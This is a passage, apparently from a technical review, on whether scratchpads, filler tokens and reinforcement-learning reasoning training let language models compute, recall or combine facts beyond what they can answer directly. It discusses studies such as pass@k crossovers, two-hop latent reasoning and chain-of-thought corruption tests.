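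The network learned to use the dots only when half of its training examples wrote out the pair sums, in a form where no sum depended on another. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, it did no better than without them. When the written examples used steps that depended on earlier steps, as ordinary working does, what the network learned failed to carry over to dots in eight of nine training runs.

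They also argued that filler cannot take a transformer outside TC⁰ as long as the number of dots is polynomial in the input length. If the usual conjectures hold, dots therefore cannot replace the scratchpad in the five-object problem.

### What large models do with filler

Brauer and colleagues found that some recent large models can use filler without being trained to. They tested DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with a trillion. Each prompt included five solved examples that also contained filler but no written reasoning.

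The cleanest task is a short system of equations, because the prompt contains everything the model needs. For example, if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? The model has to find that da is 81 before it can get the answer, 164. Filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On three other tasks, which also required recalling facts, the gains ranged from 3 to 18 points.

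Filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet worked about equally well. Scrambled numbers or letters did worse, and filler placed before the question did not help. Kimi K2.5, with its normal reasoning suppressed, rose from 31% to 46% on the equations, and it could also benefit from filler it wrote itself. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on one task but not on addition.

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see what happens at the dots. This method converts the numbers inside the network at a given layer and position into a score for each token, as if that layer were the last. The team combined these scores across layers and filler positions. For the equations, the middle value (81 in the example) was then among the two highest-scoring numbers in 82% of the cases that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly.

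For sums of two facts, the first fact was easiest to read at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the total just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts were usually still readable but the total was missing.

A readable number might not affect the answer, so the team also swapped the contents of the filler positions between questions. They used 409 pairs of equation problems with the same final calculation but different middle values. After a swap, the other question's answer rose on average from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible answers. The model's answer changed 35% of the time, but it became the other question's answer only 6% of the time, so the filler positions influence the answer but don't fully control it.

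On the equations, the pattern with filler looked like that of an ordinary direct answer spread over more positions, with earlier quantities appearing in earlier layers. With a real scratchpad, each quantity appeared just before the model wrote it. This fits the theory that filler adds parallel rather than serial computation, although Brauer and colleagues say they compared the patterns by eye, on one task. They also chose tasks whose intermediate values are single numbers or names, which are the easiest to find.

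The choice of filler can distort the result. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B on three artificial tasks. Every type of filler helped with counting variables, and none helped with arithmetic. On the third task, four-digit multiplication, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points, while lists of animals or colours reduced it to almost zero, apparently because they led the model to give a different kind of response. A tester should therefore try several types before concluding that filler doesn't help. Even where filler helped, it helped less than an ordinary scratchpad, so the extra positions alone did not account for the scratchpad's whole gain.

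### Cutting and corrupting the steps

Other tests keep the scratchpad but change part of it. Suppose a model is calculating (47 × 86 + 39) × 12 and has written "47 × 86 = 4042". The tester changes 4042 to 4052 and lets the model continue. If it then writes 4091 and answers 49,092, it has used the altered line. If it still gives the correct answer, 48,972, it may not have needed the line, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it.

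In a truncation test, the tester cuts off the scratchpad after each sentence in turn and asks the model to answer immediately. If the answer stops changing after the second sentence, the remaining sentences did not affect it.

Lanham and colleagues ran both tests on their 175-billion-parameter model. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the scratchpad changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and accuracy rose from 28% to 43%. On three sets of school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time. The tasks ranked in a similar order when the researchers inserted mistakes into the scratchpad.

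A model's answers can depend on its scratchpad without being more accurate. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, ranked second for how much the answers depended on the scratchpad, but accuracy was 42% without it and 43% with it. Using the scratchpad must have changed about as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

In these tests, a stated final answer can also hide the effect of the earlier steps. If the tester changes 4042 but leaves "so the answer is 48972" at the end, the model may copy the last line. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that this copying explains many results of corruption studies. A model may need every step while writing but use only the stated answer when reading the finished text. The tester should therefore remove that statement, or cut the text at the altered step and let the model continue from there. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions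 on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) uses the second approach for reasoning models, with another model writing one plausible but wrong next step.

Questions that the model can answer directly also make scratchpads look less important than they are. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) excludes them by keeping only cases where the model answers incorrectly without a scratchpad and becomes much more confident in the correct answer with the full scratchpad. It then checks after each sentence of the scratchpad whether the model has settled on an answer and whether that answer matches its final one.

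Individual cases vary a lot. In one example from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had to find the fastest of five runners. It gave its answer a probability of 97% from the first step, then correctly worked out the average speeds over ten more steps. In another, the probability that a model of similar size gave its answer rose from 0% to 100% between the second and third steps. In a third, Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct option a probability of at least 89% throughout, but its written calculation reached a different number, so someone who read only the working would have concluded that the model had got the question wrong.

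### The argument that reasoning is mainly hidden

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should look for reasoning primarily in the network's internal states. The gain from a scratchpad could come from the hidden states, the written text, or extra computation of any kind, and Wang proposes six conditions to tell these explanations apart. One is the unmodified model. Two others alter the text or the hidden states, and each has a control that uses the same amount of computation without the relevant content. The last condition only adds computation.

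The case for hidden states rests on three observations. Written reasoning often misrepresents how a model reached its answer. Researchers can sometimes read an answer from the hidden states before the model writes it. Some interventions on hidden states improve reasoning without a scratchpad. Wang acknowledges that many of these studies don't match the amount of computation.

Wang also ran tests with matched computation on three models. On a corrected version of GSM8K, methods that act on hidden states did best, by 1.9 points. Corrupting the text while keeping certain hidden states also did less damage than the reverse, by 4.9 points. But on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, methods based on written text did best by 2.3 points in a set-up that made the answer depend on a written plan. On MATH, extra computation did best by 3.4 points, and on programming there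 was no clear winner. Hidden states did best on only one of the four public benchmarks, and all the margins were small. This is weak evidence for treating hidden states as the default explanation, even as a working hypothesis that further tests could overturn, which is how Wang presents it.

Early answers are also weak evidence that the model didn't need its scratchpad. Hidden states produce every token the model writes, and later hidden states depend on those tokens. If an answer is readable after the third sentence but not before the first, those three sentences may have been essential, even if the model has not yet stated its conclusion. Only a direct-answer test can show that the model could have reached the answer without them.

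Liang and Pan (2026) show how hidden reasoning can break down on longer problems in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* They studied a three-layer network that learned to use six internal steps instead of written ones by imitating the hidden states of a version that wrote its steps out. Its task was to start with a number, then repeatedly multiply by the next input, add 1 and take the remainder after dividing by 50.

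Liang and Pan could read the intermediate values from the internal steps when there were two or three rounds. In the two-round case, accuracy fell to 3.8% when they blocked the answer position's access to those steps. With four or more rounds, they could usually find only the last one or two intermediate values.

They think the network used a shortcut. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders after division by 50, so much of what came before no longer affects the result. When they replaced 50 with a prime number, multiplying by anything except zero no longer lost information. Accuracy then dropped, and the intermediate values became hard or impossible to read. The network is tiny, so its limits are weak evidence about large models, but the result shows that training a model to reason internally doesn't guarantee that it will carry out every step.

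### A baseline that moves

Training can change what a model can answer directly. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) described a method that starts with a model that writes out its steps and gradually removes those steps during further training. The resulting models can directly answer questions that they previously needed a scratchpad for. Sprague and colleagues took such results as a sign that models may not be making full use of the steps they write.

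If a model needs a scratchpad for our sum in January but can answer directly after this kind of training in June, the January model could not do the sum unaided because of its weights, not its architecture. The June model also had worked steps in its training data, so its success doesn't show that the January model already had the ability.

Such training doesn't always close the gap. Kurtulush cites an older experiment by Cobbe and colleagues, in which a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of GSM8K problems after training on full solutions, but 5.2% after training on final answers alone. Removing the steps gradually may work better than omitting them from the start. Even then, a network's number of layers limits how many steps it can internalize when each depends on the one before.

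Direct answers can also improve with model size alone. In Kurtulush's results, the smaller Qwen scored 23% on GSM8K when answering directly, and the larger one scored 40%. A claim that "the unaided model cannot do this" may therefore not hold for the next release.

### How to interpret the results

All these tests compare a model's answers with a scratchpad to its direct answers. They don't show whether the pretrained model could have done as well with a scratchpad, or whether the same model without one would have succeeded with more attempts.

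| Result | What a judge can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers are as good as scratchpad answers | The unaided model can already reach these conclusions | Whether it computes the answers or has memorised them |
| The scratchpad helps, and filler helps as much | Extra computation is enough, and the written content is not necessary | Whether the model uses the content anyway when it has it |
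| The scratchpad helps, filler does not, and an altered step changes the answer to match | The model used its written results to reach an answer that it could not reach directly | Whether other weights could produce the answer in one pass |
| The scratchpad helps, but changing or removing later steps has no effect | Nothing shows that the later steps contributed | Whether earlier steps mattered, or the model corrected the change |
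| Direct answers catch up after more training | The earlier failure came from the weights | Whether the new model can handle deeper problems |
| The scratchpad makes answers worse | Little, until someone has checked the token limit and the scoring | Whether the steps themselves misled the model |

Kurtulush's maths results show a large gain over the unaided model that grows with the number of steps, as one would expect if the model lacks the serial depth to answer directly. But Kurtulush did not test filler or altered steps on the three models, so the results alone cannot show how much of the gain came from the written working and how much from the extra computation.

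## Facts a model holds but cannot recall or combine in one step

A scratchpad can also help with questions that need hardly any calculation. To describe the climate of France's capital, a model only has to recall that the capital is Paris and that Paris has an oceanic climate. Models often fail to answer such questions directly even when they can state both facts separately.

The baseline is again the unaided model. The models all answer without tools, so every fact they use comes from their training or their prompt.

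### Facts that never appear together

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) traces the problem to the way training text spreads facts across documents. A Wikipedia page about a country usually names its capital, and a page about a city usually describes its climate, but pages about countries rarely describe the capital's climate.

Suppose A, B and C can each be 0 or 1, and A is 1 half the time. B matches A 90% of the time, and C matches B 80% of the time. The training data contains many A–B pairs and many B–C pairs, but no A–C pairs. If A is 1, how likely is C to be 1?

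A model that answers directly has nothing to go on except how often C is 1 overall, which is 50%. A model that steps through B can combine the two relationships it has learned:

P(C = 1 | A = 1) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The model doesn't have to do this sum explicitly. It writes a value for B, which is 1 in nine attempts out of ten, and then gives the probability of C for that value, which is 0.8 if B is 1 and 0.2 otherwise. The average over many attempts is 0.74.

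This answer assumes that A affects C only through B, which the training pairs cannot confirm. Without that assumption, the pairs are consistent with any probability from 0.70 to 0.90, so the direct estimate of 0.5 is wrong either way.

### What the theorem proves

Prystawski and colleagues prove a general version for a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. The training data shows only neighbouring pairs. The model q is the one that minimises

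R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q)

where p is the distribution of the training data, u is the uniform distribution, and H is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly q predicts data from the other distribution. The second term pulls the model towards treating all possibilities as equally likely.

For two variables that never appear together, only the second term applies, so the direct estimate gives each of the m possible values a probability of 1/m. For neighbouring variables, the model learns a mixture of the true probability and 1/m. Chaining these mixtures gives an average estimate of λp + (1 − λ)/m, where p is now the true probability and λ is between 0 and 1. The squared bias (the squared distance between the average estimate and the true probability) is therefore (1 − λ)² times that of the direct estimate.

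If each step in the example gives 10% of the weight to the uniform distribution, λ is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The estimate is then 0.81 × 0.74 + 0.19 × 0.5, or about 0.69, and the squared bias falls from 0.058 to 0.002.

The proof also requires each outcome's probabilities to add up to one across the possible conditions, as they do in the example. It applies to the best possible q of any kind, not to a transformer specifically. The theorem does not explain why transformers in experiments defaulted to the target's overall frequency instead of the uniform distribution. In the example, both are 0.5.

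### When stepping through the middle helps

Prystawski and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on ten artificial worlds, each with 100 variables and random links between them. Each training sample showed only a neighbourhood of closely linked variables. In each world, the researchers chose 25 pairs of strongly related variables and never showed both members of a pair in the same sample. They then had the models estimate the probability of one member given the other.

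Stepping through intermediate variables gave much more accurate estimates than answering directly, but only if the variables shown together in training were actually linked. It made little difference when the training samples showed nearly all the variables at once. Models trained on groupings from a different world stayed inaccurate even with the intermediate steps, because the variables they saw together had little influence on one another. Stepping through irrelevant variables was no better than answering directly, so the extra tokens alone did not produce the gain.

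The team averaged ten reasoning chains for each estimate, and reasoning in steps beat the direct estimate only when they averaged more than three chains. Repeating the direct estimate would not have improved it, because the model gives the same probability every time.

More training can also make the steps unnecessary. A model trained on full samples, with no pairs withheld, eventually gave direct answers as accurate as the stepwise answers. This took about 650 million tokens, compared with about 200 million for a model that saw only neighbourhoods and used steps.

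### Two invented facts in separate documents

Real facts are awkward for testing this in language models, because the combined answer may appear in the training data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, therefore invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They made 693 trios like Russ, Hay and Showing.

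To teach the general skill of combining facts, the training data for 450 trios included both facts and the combined question, answered both with and without written steps. For the other 243 trios, the data included only the two facts, in separate documents. With 30 wordings of each item, the data totaled 68,580 question-answer pairs.

The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on this data, then asked questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" about the 243 trios. All four models had learned the separate facts, and they answered these questions well with a scratchpad but no better than chance without one.

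More attempts would eventually have produced the correct city, but only by chance. For the two open models, Llama and Qwen, the team could measure the probability of any answer, and the correct city was on average no more likely than a city taken from another question.

But the scratchpad's success depended partly on worked examples in the training data. When the team removed them, Llama's accuracy with a scratchpad fell sharply, although the model still held the separate facts.

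The order of the layers probably does not explain the failure. To answer in one pass, the network has to find Hay before it can look up Hay's birthplace, so it would fail if the layers that hold the birthplace came before the layers that hold the marriage. But if the order were random, the layers would be in the right order about half the time, and accuracy would be around 50%. Direct answers also failed when the team forced the right order by training Llama's earlier layers on marriages and later layers on birthplaces.

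Balesni and colleagues speculate that the network represents Hay in two ways that don't match. While learning about Russ, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. To look up the birthplace, it needs "Hay" as an input, and the form that works for one may not work for the other. Writing the name down would avoid this, because the network then reads it as an ordinary word on the next pass.

### When direct answers did combine two facts

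Llama could sometimes answer directly when both facts had appeared in the same training document. But this is weak evidence that it combined them, because a document that mentions Russ, Hay and Showing also lets the model link Russ to Showing without going through Hay. When the documents also contained facts about ten other couples, accuracy fell back to chance.

Llama also did better than chance when the prompt contained both facts, mixed with facts about ten other trios. In that case, it did not have to retrieve anything from its weights.

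The most convincing successes combined an invented fact with a real one. In one example, the team trained Llama on the invented fact that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and directly answered about 20% of the combined questions. Nobody had written the combined answers before, so Llama must have made both look-ups in a single pass.

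A single pass can therefore perform two look-ups, so the failure with two invented facts must come from how the weights stored them. The team does not know why one real fact makes such a difference.

### What studies of real facts add

Balesni and colleagues also tested models released up to April 2025 on real facts, with questions such as who founded a particular band's record label. They counted only questions where the model knew both facts and could not answer from part of the question alone. The models did better with a scratchpad, although the gain may be smaller for larger models. Without a scratchpad, many models got no answers right in most categories of question.

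Other studies suggest that some models do combine real facts in a single pass, though their scores on such questions overstate how often they do it. Balesni and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, which found that memorised answers explain most but not all of the correct answers models give without written reasoning. They also cite Lindsey and colleagues, who examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it looked up both facts in sequence but also used shortcuts that skipped the intermediate fact. In 2026, Brauer and colleagues found that filler helped two much larger models on tasks that required recalling facts.

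### Single facts that need no inference

A scratchpad can even help with questions that don't require combining facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. They asked 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a varied set of factual questions, about 90% of which involve a single fact, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses templates such as who wrote a given book.

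With 100 answers sampled per question in each mode, reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, and the gap often widened as the number of attempts grew. In some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k almost doubled. Questions that the dataset labels as needing several steps or reasoning did not clearly benefit more than the rest, although there were too few for a precise comparison.

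Gekhman and colleagues describe some of the answers as "effectively unreachable" without reasoning. But 100 failed attempts show only that the chance of success per attempt is probably below about 3%. They also compare equal numbers of attempts with and without reasoning, even though an attempt with reasoning uses many more tokens.

They found evidence for two mechanisms in Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of which is extra computation. When they replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, single-attempt accuracy was higher than with reasoning off, rising from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the gain did not come just from switching reasoning on.

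With real reasoning, the scores were 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly smaller versions of the two sets, so meaningless filler text provided most of the gain when only one attempt was allowed. Real reasoning had a clearer advantage when many attempts were allowed. Very long filler was worse than moderately long filler.

The other mechanism is priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. The model answered "Jitari Malla" when asked to name the 10th king of Nepal without reasoning, but when it reasoned first, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra.

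To test priming, the team extracted the facts from each scratchpad and removed any that repeated the question or stated the answer. They then gave the remaining facts to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k, while meaningless text of the same length recovered much less. For the Nepal question, the list of earlier kings was enough.

Some of these lists still mentioned the correct answer in another context, which could have been a hint. When the team removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the gain shrank but did not disappear.

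### Facts that are stored but hard to reach

If related facts help a model recall an answer, the answer was probably already in its weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using 13 models and eight answers to each question. One example is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

The study counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one where it probably learned it. The model is given a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the key name, and it either continues the passage or answers a question about the missing name, in both cases without reasoning. The fact counts as encoded if the model is right more than half the time on either task.

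The condition for knowing a fact is stricter. The model must answer each of four questions correctly more than half the time without seeing the passage. Two questions follow the direction of the original text, such as where Oasis first played, and two reverse it, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they still failed to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts. With reasoning, this fell to 11% or 12%.

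Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. The table covers only encoded facts, and popularity means how many people visit the Wikipedia page.

| Model and type of fact or question | Recalled without reasoning | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, most popular fifth | 84.6% | 11.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro, least popular fifth | 63.3% | 20.1 points |
| GPT-5, original direction | 82.9% | 12 points |
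| GPT-5, reverse direction | 74% | 19 points |

Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from four options. So the models had stored the connection in a form that let them recognise the answer even when they could not produce it.

In models with reasoning training, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most 20% of those that were not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps models find facts they already hold. If it worked mainly by deducing answers from other facts, or by producing more varied guesses, whether a fact was encoded should matter less. They also found that reasoning made these models more consistent in their correct answers, whereas more varied guessing would make them less consistent.

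This comparison has a few weaknesses. A model that has encoded 95% to 98% of the facts is missing only about 40 to 110, too few to measure its recovery rate on them precisely. A model may also fail the test for a fact it has stored, or pass by working out the missing name from the passage, although the team tried to exclude names that were easy to guess. The passage could also act as a primer, much like the list of Nepalese kings. The test therefore shows that a model can produce a fact with enough help, but not that it holds the fact in a particular place in its weights.

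### Whether a recalled or combined fact is new

A fact recalled with a scratchpad is new only compared with what the model would have answered without one. The model had already learned it from text that stated it. The scratchpad made this stored information usable, which raises the V-information described earlier but adds no information about the world. Calling the name of Nepal's tenth king a conclusion the model derived would therefore be misleading.

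A combined fact has a better claim to being a new conclusion. No training document stated where Russ's spouse was born, and the unaided models could only guess the city. The same models could identify it with a scratchpad. The answer is new relative to the unaided model, even if that model gets many attempts. But it follows from two facts in the training data, so the scratchpad was used to derive the answer and supplied no premise. The result also doesn't show that the architecture needs a scratchpad to combine facts, since Llama combined other pairs without one.

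When the facts are real, anyone who makes this claim also has to rule out that the combined answer was in the training data. This is difficult even for researchers with access to the data, because they would have to search for every way of wording the answer.

Combining probabilities can involve an extra assumption. Suppose a model has read that a drug lowers blood pressure and that lower blood pressure reduces the risk of stroke. It might conclude that the drug reduces the risk of stroke, which nobody may have written before. This assumes that the drug doesn't also affect that risk in another way. If it does, the new conclusion could be false even though both premises are true.

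### How false intermediate facts mislead the answer

A model that recalls facts in its scratchpad can also recall them wrongly. In the invented data, Russ is married to Hay. If the model writes that Russ is married to Ha, another person in the data, it can correctly recall that Ha was born in a city called Active and still give the wrong birthplace for Russ's spouse.

Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check each fact extracted from the scratchpads. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of scratchpads whose facts were all correct led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. So even on the easier set, more than a quarter of the scratchpads with only true facts ended in a wrong answer.

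Hard questions could explain part of the difference, because they may produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. The team compared scratchpads with and without false facts for the same question, using only questions that had at least ten of each. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the success rate without them. The fitted line had a slope of 0.84 on one set and 0.86 on the other, where 1 would mean no difference.

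This evidence is weaker than it seems. With as few as ten scratchpads in a group, random variation in the success rates would push the slope below 1 even if false facts did no harm. The model also produced the false facts itself, so poor recall on a given attempt might have caused both the false fact and the wrong answer. The tests that alter a step, described in the previous section, are better evidence that a false line can change an answer.

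The checking was also imperfect. The checker had instructions to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence either way, and people reviewed only 20 of its verdicts.

False facts in a scratchpad can still be a useful warning sign. In a simulation, the team kept only scratchpads that stated facts, all of which had passed the check. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. More than half of each gain came from dropping scratchpads that stated no facts at all. The rest depended on a search engine, so the model did not achieve it with its scratchpad alone.

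## Whether reasoning training goes beyond the pretrained model

The last two sections compared the same weights with and without a scratchpad. Reasoning training changes the weights, so the baseline is now the pretrained model, which also writes a scratchpad. Neither model has tools during the tests. Some of the studies start from a model that had already received more training after pretraining, so their results are weaker evidence about pretrained models.

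### How reasoning training works

Reasoning training, which many researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, repeats three steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at each question.
2. A program compares each final answer with an answer key, or runs tests on the model's code. It gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. An optimiser adjusts the weights so that the tokens in successful attempts become more probable and those in failed attempts less probable.

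Suppose a model makes eight attempts at (47 × 86 + 39) × 12, and two of them end in 48,972. A widely used method called GRPO gives each attempt a score, known as its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two correct attempts each score about +1.73 and the six wrong ones about −0.58. The optimiser adjusts the probability of every token in an attempt according to the attempt's score.

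If all eight attempts at a question fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the question then contributes nothing to the update. So with this kind of training, the model learns least from the questions furthest beyond its ability.

### Pass@k curves that cross

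*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that reasoning training adds nothing new. For maths, the researchers compared pretrained Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B) and Llama 3.1 8B models with versions that had received reasoning training. On six benchmarks, they drew between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem, each up to 16,384 tokens long. Both versions got the same prompt, without worked examples.

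The trained models did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the pretrained 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same reversal in programming and visual reasoning, though the starting models in those tests had already learned to follow instructions or imitate a reasoning model.

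They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a set of 821 other Omni-MATH problems and in MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
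| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The gain at one attempt is far larger than the loss at 256 attempts. The loss also takes time to appear. After 150 training steps, the trained model was still slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts, and so were versions trained with five other algorithms.

Each training step used 128 questions with eight attempts at each, so the run's 450 steps came to about 230 attempts per question. If a question's success rate stayed at one in 1,000, there would be only a 21% chance of even one success to reinforce. It is therefore unsurprising that the run mostly strengthened solutions that would also appear in 256 samples from the pretrained model. But success rates can change during training. The model uses the same weights for every question, so practice on easier questions can make a harder one solvable even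 if no earlier attempt at it succeeded.

The trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students. The pretrained model solved the same 19 and four more. In a published subset of a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the pretrained model. They used perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to a text's tokens. The trained model's responses had perplexities similar to those of the pretrained model's more typical responses. But the test covered only two problems, and an average over thousands of tokens can hide a few improbable choices on which the solution depends.

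The crossing can also depend on the length limit for each attempt. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) compares DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model with reasoning training, with its starting model on the same 1,000 prompts. With a limit of 8,000 tokens per attempt, the curves did not cross. At 16,000 they appeared to cross, but the difference was not statistically reliable. At 32,000 the crossing was reliable. Short limits cut off the starting model's attempts more often, so the results understated what it could do.

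### What support preservation proves

The first version of *The Invisible Leash* offered a theoretical reason for these results. A model's support on a question is the set of correct responses to which it gives a probability above zero. Wu and colleagues proved that if training uses only the model's own samples, the trained model's support lies inside the starting model's support. A response with a probability of exactly zero is never sampled, so training cannot reward it. The trained model therefore cannot beat the starting model as the number of attempts goes to infinity.

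As the first section explained, the softmax gives every finite text a probability above zero. The starting model's support therefore already contains every correct response, so the theorem does not rule out any of them.

Wu and colleagues therefore proved a second version for responses that start with a very low probability. After one further update, the probability of such a response is at most

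γ + (1 − γ) × e^β × (τ + √(2δ))

Here γ is the share of deliberate exploration, β is the strength of the reward, τ is the threshold below which a probability counts as low, and δ is the limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's distribution from the starting one.

This bound is also weak. Even at its tightest, when γ, β and τ are all zero, a δ of only 0.01 nats allows a probability of 14%. To keep the probability below one in 10,000, Wu and colleagues' example threshold, δ would have to be below 0.000000005 nats. Yue and colleagues put no penalty on divergence in their main training runs, so nothing in those runs enforced such a limit.

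A later version of the paper includes a more useful calculation. Suppose a model answers a question correctly once in 1,000 attempts, and training multiplies the weight of every correct response by 999, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The success rate rises to 50%, although the correct responses keep the same probabilities relative to one another. Whether the model seems to have learned to solve a new problem or become more reliable at an old one depends on whether it is allowed ten attempts or 10,000.

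Wu and colleagues also prove that this kind of reweighting, applied separately to each question, never lowers pass@k at any k. The losses in real experiments must therefore have another cause, such as the small number of samples or changes made for one question that affect another.

### ProRL and the puzzles that improved

The main opposing evidence from 2025 is ProRL, in which Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual. According to Wu and colleagues, the ProRL team argued that earlier studies relied too heavily on maths, where the starting models had already been trained so much that they had little left to explore. The team reported large gains at high k on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles that were difficult for the starting model. That model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, is not a plain pretrained model (see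 the first section).

Wu and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested the model themselves. In one puzzle, the model must find a valid colouring of a graph with 20 points. ProRL solved 88% of these in one attempt, while the starting model solved none. The starting model solved 41% with 1,024 attempts and 90% with 4,096. On Boxnet, whose answers must follow a strict data format, the starting model needed 16,384 attempts to reach 34.5%. ProRL reached 34.3% with 512 attempts and 49% with 16,384.

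Some of this gain may come from answer formatting. ProRL had learned the answer format from training on Reasoning Gym, while the starting model often gave answers that the checker could not parse. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and made the checker more tolerant before running these tests, so formatting is less likely to explain the whole difference.

On standard benchmarks, by contrast, ProRL lost more questions than it gained. Wu and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of up to 8,192 attempts succeeded in maths, or any of 2,048 in other subjects. ProRL solved 36 questions that its starting model missed, but missed 163 that the starting model solved. Both models solved 2,400. Four other trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters also lost more questions than they gained, though the differences were smaller. Some of these gains and losses must be due to chance,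 because a question with a very low success rate may be solved in one set of samples and missed in the next.

ProRL therefore shows that training can let a model solve some problems with thousands of times less compute, but it doesn't show that training widens the overall range of problems a model can solve.

### Adding a teacher

Reasoning training gets no signal from questions that a model always fails, and Cai and colleagues tried to fix this. They first sampled each question 256 times, with three random seeds, to estimate how many attempts the model needed. They then picked 20 questions near the limit of its ability, half of them unsolved after 256 attempts, and trained the model on solutions from a teacher. Finally, they ran ordinary reasoning training on questions of suitable difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times.

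They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while reasoning training without the teacher lowered it by 0.5. At least three of the starting models had already learned to follow instructions or imitate a reasoning model.

The improvement at 256 attempts is good evidence that the trained models could solve more problems within that budget. But they also learned from the teacher's solutions, which are outside information. A reward gives at most one bit of information about whether an attempt succeeded, while a written solution can show a method that the model would almost never have tried. Crediting the improvement to reinforcement learning would require a comparison with a model that had learned from the same solutions without the reasoning training.

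Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, without reinforcement learning, beat its pretrained starting model at every number of attempts. Its new solutions came from a stronger model, so this doesn't show that a model can discover them from rewards alone.

### What changes inside the network

Two studies from 2026 looked for the source of the gain. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the numbers inside a network into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They used the same list for every stage of training so they could track changes in how strongly each feature responded.

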